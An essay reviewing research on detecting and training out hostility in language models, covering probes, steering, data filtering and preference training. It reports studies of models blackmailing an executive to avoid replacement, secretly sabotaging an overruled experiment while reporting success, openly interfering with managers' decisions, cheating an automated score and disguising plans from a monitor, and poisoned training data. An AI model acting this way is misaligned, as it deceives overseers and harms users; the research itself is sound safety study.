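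Hostility directions seem to be common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports one that worked as expected in each of the nine models tested, the largest with 3 billion weights. Similar pushes along the direction changed the reading by 18 units in one model and by 3,752 in another, mostly because the models' activations are arranged differently. Developers would therefore have to set the alarm threshold separately for each model.

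Strong steering can also give misleading results. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's text stayed fluent when it was steered towards joy, but mostly turned into garbled profanity when it was steered towards anger. A model producing garbled text can't carry out an attack, so its failure to do so isn't evidence that anger is harmless.

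### Anger, pain and general unpleasantness

A probe for anger may only be detecting unpleasantness in general. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) describes how seven models represented 36,308 short texts, which people had labelled with 28 emotion categories. The activations separated most clearly into two clusters. If those clusters are roughly pleasant and unpleasant, a carelessly built anger probe could give a false positive whenever a user is grieving.

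Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, did more to rule this out. They looked for a direction associated with pain, including humiliation and rejection, and compared it with directions for fear, sadness and negative emotion in general. In all 25 models they tested, the pain reading was higher when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering. The reading fell when the researchers reworded the insults so that users aimed them at themselves. The activations therefore carry some information about who is under attack.

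A detector built around insults might miss other provocations. Threats to shut the model down moved the fear direction much more than the pain direction, although psychologists would count both insults and threats as typical triggers of reactive aggression.

The insults also didn't lead to harm. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or tried to confuse the model, a version of Qwen, and offered it a choice between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and the photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The model never chose deletion in 560 choices. An alarm on the pain direction would therefore have given false alarms during many of these conversations.

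The researchers then steered the same model towards pain, and it chose to delete the photos 75% of the time, compared with 13% for a random direction of equal strength. Steering towards pain seems to have damaged the model's ability to avoid harm, and there is little sign that it created a wish to hurt the user. The steered model deleted its own weights just as often, and when asked which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. Harmful behaviour that gains a model nothing, such as deleting the photos, is therefore not enough to identify hostility.

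### Blackmail and desperation

A 2026 case study of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, looked for signs of a harmful choice before the model acted. In the scenario, the model works as an assistant at a company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Given the same prompt each time, it blackmails the executive in about two thirds of runs.

The study compared 83 runs that ended in blackmail with a matched set that didn't, and trained a probe at each of the model's 48 layers. When the model first noticed that it could use the affair, the probes could not reliably predict what it would do. By the end of its written reasoning, just before it acted, they reached an AUROC of about 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen blackmail run higher than a randomly chosen run without blackmail, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect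 probe would give 1.

That is well above chance but too low for a useful alarm. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs would catch only about 8% of the blackmail runs. The late timing is less of a problem, because a developer could still stop the email from going out.

Steering along the probe's direction at the layers and strengths tested moved the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. Removing the direction from every layer cut the rate to zero, but only because the model then wrote gibberish. A direction can thus let a probe detect a model's choice without giving researchers a practical way to change it.

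Another direction worked better. It came from 20 pairs of sentences, each describing the same situation once with desperation and once calmly.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with coherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

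The last column matters because any steering that makes the model incoherent will also stop the blackmail. At double strength, the random directions left no coherent output, whereas calm steering stopped the blackmail and left most of the output coherent, which suggests that the effect is specific to the calm direction. However, the study did not test random directions at single strength, where its results were clearest.

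The samples were also small, with 15 to 20 runs in each condition. Out of 15 runs, the rates would correspond to 2 cases of blackmail under calm steering, 10 without steering and 12 under desperate steering. The drop from 10 to 2 would be hard to explain by chance, but a rise from 10 to 12 could easily be luck. The results all come from one model in one scenario. The desperation direction also largely overlaps with the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 would mean that they were identical). Nobody knows why only one of the two directions changed the model's behaviour. The reason may be that the study applied them at different layers and strengths.

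Even if the effect is real, desperation is not hostility. A desperate person badly needs something and sees few ways to get it. A father who steals medicine from a chemist for his daughter may have nothing against the chemist. The model blackmails the executive to keep itself running, which is instrumental aggression. The study didn't test what the model would do if the company cancelled the replacement. A model that was only desperate would then have no reason to use the affair, whereas a hostile one might expose it anyway.

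The result complicates the idea that instrumental aggression is always unemotional. If desperation makes a model more likely to hurt people for gain, then monitoring its emotion-like states might also detect some instrumental aggression, though it wouldn't distinguish it from reactive aggression.

### What a functional state would have to do

Researchers disagree about how much these directions resemble emotions. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that emotions in living creatures have two functions. They interpret a situation according to what matters to the individual, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. They also reorganise how the individual responds. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and prepares the body to act. Anger makes people readier to confront others and more sensitive to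 broken rules. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves.

Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feelings for emotion. They point out that a group of people can share something like fear, with narrower attention and faster decisions, although the group has no single body. But they would want to see a model's emotion-like patterns cause lasting changes in several parts of its processing, not just a shift in the next word. A pattern that looks the same every time also seems to them more like a learned concept of anger than anger itself, because brain activity during a given emotion varies a great deal between people and occasions.

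Zare (2026) similarly argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that steering experiments give strong evidence that representations of emotion affect behaviour, but haven't yet shown the coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross argue less convincingly that a model can't reorganise its processing because the structure of its computation is fixed. A language model recalculates how much weight to give each earlier word every time it writes a new one, so what it attends to can change even though its structure doesn't. The choices that Berg and Kaiser recorded after switching the steering off also suggest that an induced state can last for a while.

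Their standard is also stricter than safety requires. A pattern that makes a model vindictive is dangerous even if it doesn't change the model's attention, and it would count as a functional state in the sense used here.

The debate still matters for detection, because if a model has only a concept of anger, a probe for that concept won't help much to predict what the model does next. But if anger reorganises the model's processing, testers can look for several effects at once. After an insult, the model should be quicker to read an ambiguous email from the same person as hostile, and it should object more often when rules are broken. It might also treat the next customer worse, as Zillmann's theory of lingering arousal would predict. Several of these signs together would be better evidence than a single probe.

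### Aggression neurons

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, built a detector that works while a model is writing. It relies on individual neurons, the small units inside the network that each produce one activation. For every neuron, the researchers counted how often it was active on aggressive text and on non-aggressive text. Suppose a neuron is active for 45% of the aggressive texts and 5% of the others. Dividing each figure by their sum gives *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. The researchers then calculated the entropy

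H = −(p ln p + q ln q)

The entropy is 0.69 for a neuron with no preference, 0 for one that responds to only one kind of text, and about 0.33 for the neuron in the example. From the neurons that preferred aggressive text, Basu and colleagues selected those with the lowest entropy, then kept only those that qualified in all seven languages they studied.

SEDATE averages the activity of these neurons at every step. If the average passes a threshold, SEDATE reduces the neurons' activity and steers the model towards non-aggressive text. If the average stays high for too long, SEDATE replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. In tests on seven models, SEDATE cut the share of English answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe by 1 to 56 percentage points, depending on the model.

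The method evidently reduces harmful answers, but the neurons may have little to do with aggression. The aggressive text came from TechHazardQA, a dataset of hazardous questions, and a model with strong safety training wrote the non-aggressive text. Neurons that distinguish the two collections could be responding to dangerous subject matter, or even to the style of the model that wrote the non-aggressive text. Dangerous subject matter is not the same as aggression, since someone can politely ask how to poison a reservoir and a furious letter may contain nothing hazardous. The safety classifier also detects harmful content, so its results don't show whether the neurons are related to aggression.

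One of the side effects supports the same conclusion. SEDATE made summaries of news articles worse because reports of violence and crime could activate the neurons, even though a journalist describing a stabbing isn't being hostile to anyone.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) draws a similar distinction among the ways users treat chatbots. Insulting an assistant, manipulating it and asking it for harmful content are different acts, and a single detector will detect one of them better than the others. Researchers could test SEDATE's neurons on polite requests for dangerous instructions and on insults that contain nothing dangerous. If the neurons responded mainly to the polite requests, it would be more accurate to call them "hazard neurons".

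### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that measured the right thing would mostly raise false alarms if hostility were rare. Imagine a million conversations, in 100 of which the model is hostile. The detector catches 90% of the hostile cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is the false-alarm rate that Basu and colleagues aimed for when they set their threshold. It then raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones:

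90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A second detector, equally good, checks every alarm | 81 | 100 | 45% |
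| Hostility is 100 times as common | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

A second check helps a lot if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But a probe and a filter for hostile language might both wrongly flag the same crime story, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

The last row contains perhaps the best argument that reactive hostility is easier to detect. Testers can insult the model to make hostility more common in the conversations they examine. This doesn't make the detector more accurate, but a larger share of its alarms will be real. Instrumental aggression is harder to elicit, because the model has to believe that an attack would further its goals.

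In ordinary use, where testers can't raise the rate, an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time could still be worth having if the response causes little disruption, such as taking a closer look or holding back an email for a minute. It would be a bad reason to shut down a hospital's computer system.

### Varying provocation and payoff separately

None of these studies directly compares how easily reactive and instrumental aggression can be detected. An experiment could make this comparison by varying provocation and payoff independently, much as Abdurahman and colleagues varied their two kinds of threat.

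Suppose an AI agent manages bookings for a university's electron microscope, and a professor asks it to find a slot this week. A doctoral student has a slot on Thursday. The agent could cancel it without permission, and the student would then miss a deadline. In half the runs the student has been polite to the agent, and in the other half the student has abused it and falsely accused it of losing bookings. Independently of this, either another slot is free or the student's slot is the only one that would suit the professor. The prompt never tells the agent how it feels. The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often the agent cancels the student's booking:

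| | Another slot is free | Only the student's slot will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite student** | 1% | 20% |
| **Abusive student** | 6% | 40% |

Provocation alone adds 5 percentage points and payoff alone adds 19. If the two effects added up, the agent would cancel 25% of the time when it had both motives. The 15 points above that would mean that provocation also made it more willing to harm someone for gain, as the grudge did for the steelworks AI.

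The design needs controls. In some runs, the student should be upset about a bereavement instead of abusive, to check whether unpleasant text has the same effect as abuse. A second student, who has never spoken to the agent, should have a slot that the agent could cancel just as easily. An agent with a grievance is likely to cancel the abusive student's booking, whereas one that had merely become careless about harm might cancel either. The agent should also be able to ask for a swap. If swaps usually work, an agent that is only trying to get the slot has little reason to cancel anything.

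About 200 runs for each combination would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 6%. If the true rates were 0.1% and 0.6%, they would need about 2,200 runs per combination for the same chance.

The researchers could then run an anger probe and a language filter on every conversation. A cancellation is most likely due to provocation when the student is abusive and another slot is free, and most likely due to the payoff when the student is polite and no other slot will do. If reactive hostility is easier to detect, the monitors should catch a larger share of cancellations in the first case than in the second, at the same false alarm rate. The researchers should also repeat the experiment after training the agent to be polite, since it might stop complaining about the student but still cancel the booking.

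## Whether hostility can be trained out

If training made the booking agent polite but it still cancelled the abusive student's slot, its hostility would remain and be harder to notice. Animal breeders have a similar problem because they also select for visible behaviour. They have been doing so for much longer than AI developers, and have had time to see what else changes with that behaviour.

### Belyaev's foxes

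In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes to test whether selection for tameness alone could produce the other changes seen in domestic animals. Most of the foxes responded to human contact with aggression, fear or both, according to *Human Social Evolution*, but a few explored the experimenter's gloved hand. Belyaev's team bred from roughly the tamest 10% of each generation. After several generations, the foxes willingly engaged with people.

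The standard formula for selective breeding shows why this can work so fast:

change per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the population)

If tameness in foxes follows a bell curve, the tamest 10% are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If only those foxes breed, and heritability is 0.3 (an assumed figure), each generation would be about half a standard deviation tamer than the last. After ten generations, the average fox would be tamer than almost all of the founders.

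The foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, which Belyaev hadn't selected for. *Being a Dog* reports a drastic fall in cortisol, a stress hormone, which suggests that the foxes had become calmer and hadn't merely stopped biting. Researchers later extended the work to mink and grey rats, and *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* studies rats that they bred to be either tame or aggressive.

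Belyaev had a head start, though, because farmers had already kept his foxes' ancestors in captivity for about fifty years. It's also doubtful that domestication removes any behaviour completely. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes that it typically changes how easily a behaviour is triggered. For example, junglefowl bred to be less afraid of people became calmer but were still as keen to perch and bathe in dust.

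### Wrangham's argument about humans

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham thinks that humans went through a similar process without a breeder. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), he argues that people are less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, but highly prone to proactive, or instrumental, aggression.

Part of Wrangham's evidence in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019) is anatomical. Domesticated mammals tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their ancestors, and *Homo sapiens* differs from earlier humans in the same way. The oldest known fossils of our lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already show these features. Wrangham adds that fights within human groups are between a hundred and a thousand times less frequent than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

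Wrangham compares nine explanations and prefers one based on language. Once men could use language to plan together, several weak fighters could agree to kill a violent bully at little risk to themselves. Over many generations, such executions would have removed men who couldn't control their tempers. Although the executions were themselves violent, Wrangham argues that they were planned, while the victims' violence was often reactive, so the killings could reduce reactive aggression without reducing planned aggression.

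Parts of the self-domestication hypothesis are hard to test. In a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, Wrangham concedes that nobody can measure how often prehistoric people executed each other. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* challenges the anatomical evidence. If the claim in its title is right, short faces and small teeth are not a reliable sign of selection against aggression.

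Others put more weight on self-control. Wrangham objects that self-control doesn't explain what stopped violent men from dominating everyone else. But the two ideas can both be true. *Honor in the Wild* describes self-control as allowing people to reduce their reactive aggression, and cites Wrangham for the view that it also increased their capacity for proactive aggression. For example, a man with self-control can hold his temper when insulted and attack later, while his enemy is asleep.

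Under the same breeding theory, if the two kinds of aggression are equally heritable, selection that lowers reactive aggression by one standard deviation lowers instrumental aggression by *r* standard deviations, where *r* is the genetic correlation between them. Instrumental aggression would fall more slowly than reactive aggression if *r* were 0.6, stay the same if *r* were zero, and rise if *r* were negative. Wrangham wrote in a 2019 paper that the relationship between low reactive aggression and proactive aggression is unknown.

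### What carries over to AI

Developers who penalise angry replies are also selecting on visible behaviour. Wrangham's argument suggests they could produce a model that never replies angrily but will still harm people for gain, especially if other parts of its training reward results.

The foxes are a more encouraging example, because selection on behaviour seems to have changed the underlying state as well. But a fox had little opportunity to fake tameness, because it didn't know what the gloved hand was for, whereas a language model may have read about the test it is taking. Breeding also can change behaviour only through changes to the whole animal, while training adjusts a model's weights directly to change its text. Training may stop at the smallest adjustment that removes angry words, even if the tendency to retaliate remains.

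Training has one large advantage over breeding. Belyaev could only choose among the foxes he had, but developers can write examples of the exact behaviour they want.

### Filtering the training data

The most obvious remedy is to remove hostile examples before the model learns from them. Developers can use an automated judge to score each text for hostility, then delete those above a threshold. They can do this with the human text used in pretraining or the sample answers used in post-training.

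Training on sample answers is a sensible place to start, at least for Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind took two Gemini models that had only been pretrained and trained them on sample answers, skipping later stages such as reinforcement learning. On most safety tests, the two models behaved much like the finished products.

Yet Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering those answers often fails. The researchers took 10,000 prompts and trained a pretrained Gemini model on different sets of answers to them. When another Gemini model had written the answers, the trained model picked up that model's tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test, but it didn't when the answers were those originally used to train a different model, Olmo.

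The researchers then looked at the 540 prompts where either set of answers involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on these prompts alone removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's remaining answers apparently implied much the same character, so the model still learned it after the deletion, whereas Olmo's answers gave it something else to learn.

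Negative emotion under repeated rejection followed a different pattern. It fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's own, but the source of the answers made little difference, and the researchers don't know why.

In other experiments, filtering the training data had almost no effect on misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a method in which a student model writes answers and a misaligned teacher model guides its training on them. An automated judge removed the student's misaligned or incoherent answers, 15–20% of the total, before they could affect its weights. Afterwards, the student based on Llama gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. The results for Qwen and OLMo were similar.

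A filter may also appear to have worked when it hasn't. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments with 6,000 training examples, some of them deliberately wrong. Behavioural tests detected misalignment only once the share of wrong examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. Below that threshold, the tests gave a misalignment score of 0%, but the model's activations already showed signs of misalignment.

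Someone who wanted to get past a filter would have other options. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. It succeeded after enough attempts, mostly through fiction and role-play. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that bad examples with little effect by themselves can create a hidden trigger once developers add clean examples for contrast. A filter that judges each text separately can't catch this, because the effect depends on the combination.

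### Adding better stories and better reasons

If a model fills gaps with whatever character the rest of its data suggests, developers can try adding data that suggests a better one. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this by further training a pretrained model on two kinds of machine-written text: documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the model ordinary chat training and put it through the blackmail test. With a large, well-constructed set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

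About 12,000 of the stories are especially relevant to reactive hostility. Their AI characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described how they did it. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the emotional skills caused the improvement, because any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well. They also didn't test whether the model became harder to provoke.

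They compared this with training on the problem directly. They gave models thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and trained on only the responses in which it didn't act unethically. In the table, misbehaviour means blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, except in the last row, which covers only blackmail.

| Added training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
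|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 22% | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | 22% | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories | 65% | 19% |

The result in the first row is surprisingly weak, given how closely the examples resembled the test. The advice conversations were quite unlike the test but worked as well as the largest set of direct examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

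This suggests that training on examples of a model ignoring insults wouldn't be enough to remove hostility. Developers could also train the model to explain why an insult doesn't justify deleting someone's files, or to advise a user who wants to get back at a colleague. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on retaliation.

### Preference training on calm answers

The best evidence about emotional reactions comes from Soligo and colleagues' attempt to make Gemma less distressed when users kept rejecting its answers. To get examples of Gemma staying calm, they gave it impossible number puzzles along with reassurance, such as that it was naturally calm and didn't take criticism personally. This lowered its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 out of 10. They kept only the conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout and deleted the reassurance from them, so that Gemma would learn to stay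 calm without it.

Soligo and colleagues then tried two kinds of training. One was supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. They used 650 calm responses mixed with 500 ordinary examples, but this didn't work, and one version made Gemma slightly more emotional.

The other kind, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same question. For a calm answer *c* and a frustrated answer *f*, training reduces the quantity

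loss = −ln σ(β[ln(P(c)/P₀(c)) − ln(P(f)/P₀(f))])

Here *P* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, *P₀* is the probability before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the model learns what distinguishes the two answers. If β is 0.1 and training makes the calm answer three times as likely and the frustrated one a third as likely, the loss falls to 0.59.

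That may explain why this method worked and imitation didn't. Even Gemma's calm answers were rather anguished, and one that scored 0 included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". A model that imitates this answer learns to apologise profusely, while one that compares it with a worse answer learns to move away from whatever made the other worse.

Training on only 280 pairs reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs were all about number puzzles, but Gemma also became calmer on other questions and when users were rude. Two thirds of the frustrated answers in the pairs scored only 3 for frustration, so correcting fairly mild frustration was enough to prevent most breakdowns. Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

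The training was better at preventing distress than at ending it. When the trained model was given an extremely frustrated response to continue, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. That rate was lower than the original Gemma's but about the same as that of the version with only pretraining.

### Steering while the model writes its examples

Besides using reassuring prompts, developers can get good examples out of a badly behaved model by steering it away from the unwanted behaviour while it writes. They then switch the steering off and train the model on what it wrote, so that it learns to behave well without it.

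Anthropic reports that Claude used this technique when it acted as a researcher trying to make other models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. To reduce hostility, developers could insult a model while steering it towards calm, then train it on its replies. They should check the replies first, because strong steering can produce gibberish. They should also check what the model does with its tools, since steering towards calm might change its tone more than its actions.

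Kutasov and colleagues found that training on ethical responses reduced misbehaviour more when each example began with an instruction to be ruthless. The model may have learned to behave well even under pressure to do otherwise. Training on fair replies to insults could perhaps teach a model to stay fair when provoked.

### Changing how agents compete

Spite that comes from competition between agents needs a different remedy, because better examples won't help much if the rewards keep favouring harm. Macé and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Suppose that two trading agents train together and each receives

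reward = own profit − κ × rival's profit + μ × rival's profit

where κ measures how much the training rewards being ahead, and μ is a bonus that developers add for benefiting others. If sabotage costs an agent *c* and costs its rival *d*, it pays when

(κ − μ)d > c

Suppose an act of sabotage costs the saboteur £1,000 and does £5,000 of damage. If κ is 1 and there is no bonus, the saboteur's reward rises by 4,000. If developers reward each agent only for its own profit, κ is 0 and the saboteur's reward falls by 1,000. If they can't avoid rewarding the lead and κ stays at 1, a bonus weight μ above 0.8 makes the saboteur's reward fall.

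Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills. Games like chicken are also a problem. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and if one seems willing to crash, it makes sense for the other to swerve. Training on such games could therefore favour agents that really are willing to crash. Finally, developers could search automatically for situations that bring out spite and penalise it there.

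Hostility is difficult to train out because agents sometimes need to punish cheats. Penalising all punishment in training would make the agents easy to exploit, so developers need a way to recognise spiteful punishment. One sign would be that an agent keeps punishing at a loss to itself when nobody can learn from it, as some people do in the last round of an experiment.

Macé and colleagues report no experiments on these changes. They hope the changes would help even if developers failed to give an AI the right goals, but developers would have to predict which early motives a type of training will produce and how those motives will shape the AI's final goals. If an AI's final goal has little to do with its early motives, making those motives less spiteful may achieve nothing.

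### Automating the search for remedies

AI systems can now do much of the trial and error of finding training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude agents to work on ten problems, including deception and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose what to try next. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

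For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean across three to five tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. This kept them from doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

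According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For deception, the figure averaged 85%, compared with 20% for the ideas of six experienced human researchers, who couldn't revise them after seeing results. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For power seeking, 95% of the methods relied on preference training like that used on Gemma.

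Hostility wasn't one of the ten problems, but there is no obvious reason it couldn't be. Developers would need several different tests of how a model responds to provocation, since Chen and colleagues found that improving on only one test didn't generalise. The method can't help with forms of hostility that nobody has thought to test for or that are too rare to measure.

### Removed or only suppressed

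Soligo and colleagues looked for evidence that Gemma had merely learned to hide its distress. They first repeated the preference training on only some of the network's layers. Training only the last 20 layers, which are closest to the network's output, had little effect, but training a handful near the middle worked almost as well as training all of them. This suggests that the training changed more than Gemma's wording.

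Soligo and colleagues then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards some 1,200 emotional words. In one long conversation about an impossible puzzle, signs of anger appeared early and averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of Gemma's first answer, before sadness became dominant. When the trained model read the same conversation, no negative emotion rose more than 0.2 standard deviations above normal. This measurement could miss a state that the network doesn't represent through emotional words, and Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the measurements can only be checked against the text.

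In Gemma, training seems to have reduced the underlying state as well as its expression, much as selection did in the foxes. But that state was distress rather than hostility, and Gemma was hardly trying to hide it. A more capable model might learn to conceal anger if training penalised every sign of it.

Training might also only raise the threshold for hostility, as domestication seems to do, which would fall between removing hostility and concealing it. Suppose a model turns hostile when provocation exceeds some level, and that provocation in ordinary use follows a bell curve.

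| Threshold, in standard deviations above ordinary provocation | Hostile in ordinary use | Hostile if every provocation is 3 standard deviations worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2, before training | 2.3% | 84% |
| 4, after training | 0.003% | 16% |

Under extreme provocation, the model would still turn hostile about one time in six, even though testers who used only ordinary insults would conclude that training had almost eliminated the hostility. The trained Gemma's 38% relapse rate from extreme frustration is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. Developers should test a trained model with much worse provocation than they used in training, and give it opportunities to retaliate through actions as well as words.

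Training a model on the test itself makes concealed hostility more likely to go unnoticed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on a separate automated assessment. The training made the test less useful as a warning sign while adding little safety.

### Why goal-driven harm may come back

A model that has lost its enmity scripts has no obvious reason to reinvent them, but a capable agent can work out instrumental aggression again from its goal and circumstances. If developers train the steelworks AI never to seize the power grid but leave it valuing only steel, it may realize it could blackmail the grid's manager instead. If they train that out too, it can look for a third way. To prevent all such plans, they would have to change what the AI values or ensure it has nothing to gain from them.

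Training on 280 pairs almost eliminated Gemma's outbursts, while training another model on 10,000 examples of resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. This is weak evidence that reactive hostility is easier to train out than instrumental hostility, because the tests and training methods also differed, and better examples reduced misbehaviour to 1%. Gemma's outbursts also expressed distress over puzzles, which may be easier to remove than hostility towards a person.

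The blackmail results may not be about goal-driven harm in the relevant sense. Anthropic thinks its models learned blackmail largely from fiction, and Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play. If so, the successes show that training can remove a learned script, including one for instrumental aggression. They are much weaker evidence that training can remove a plan that a model has worked out for itself. Google DeepMind also found that Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its good behaviour probably owed more to limited ability than to training, and a more capable version might behave worse.

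A better test is whether models that no longer blackmail people pursue their goals by other means. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put 12 recent models in a simulated AI laboratory. Each model was running an experiment after its managers had overruled its ethical objections. It could comply, refuse, or interfere without permission.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one, it reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the staff would just restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. One would expect this reasoning from an agent that makes a new plan when the direct one is blocked, and the model had no apparent wish to hurt anyone.

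The Claude models often interfered, but always openly. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on Anthropic's blackmail tests, interfered in 8 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 2. The models' training may have taught them honesty more successfully than respect for other people's decisions, though Lynch and colleagues didn't test older models for comparison. They also designed the scenario by searching for failures, mainly in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in real laboratories.

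The automated researchers are a small example from outside a simulated story. Their rules banned several shortcuts, and a monitor checked their code. They still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. In 8 cases they tried to disguise a banned plan to get the monitor's approval. These agents had been through Anthropic's safety training, but pursuing a score still led to some deception.

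Reactive hostility could come back through instrumental reasoning. An agent with no anger left might calculate that a reputation for retaliating would make people treat it better, and start punishing them to build one. It would at least stop when punishing people no longer helped it.

How long any of these remedies would last depends on the training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Byrnes expects long training that rewards results to remove a model's human-like character, and neither experiment tests that prediction.
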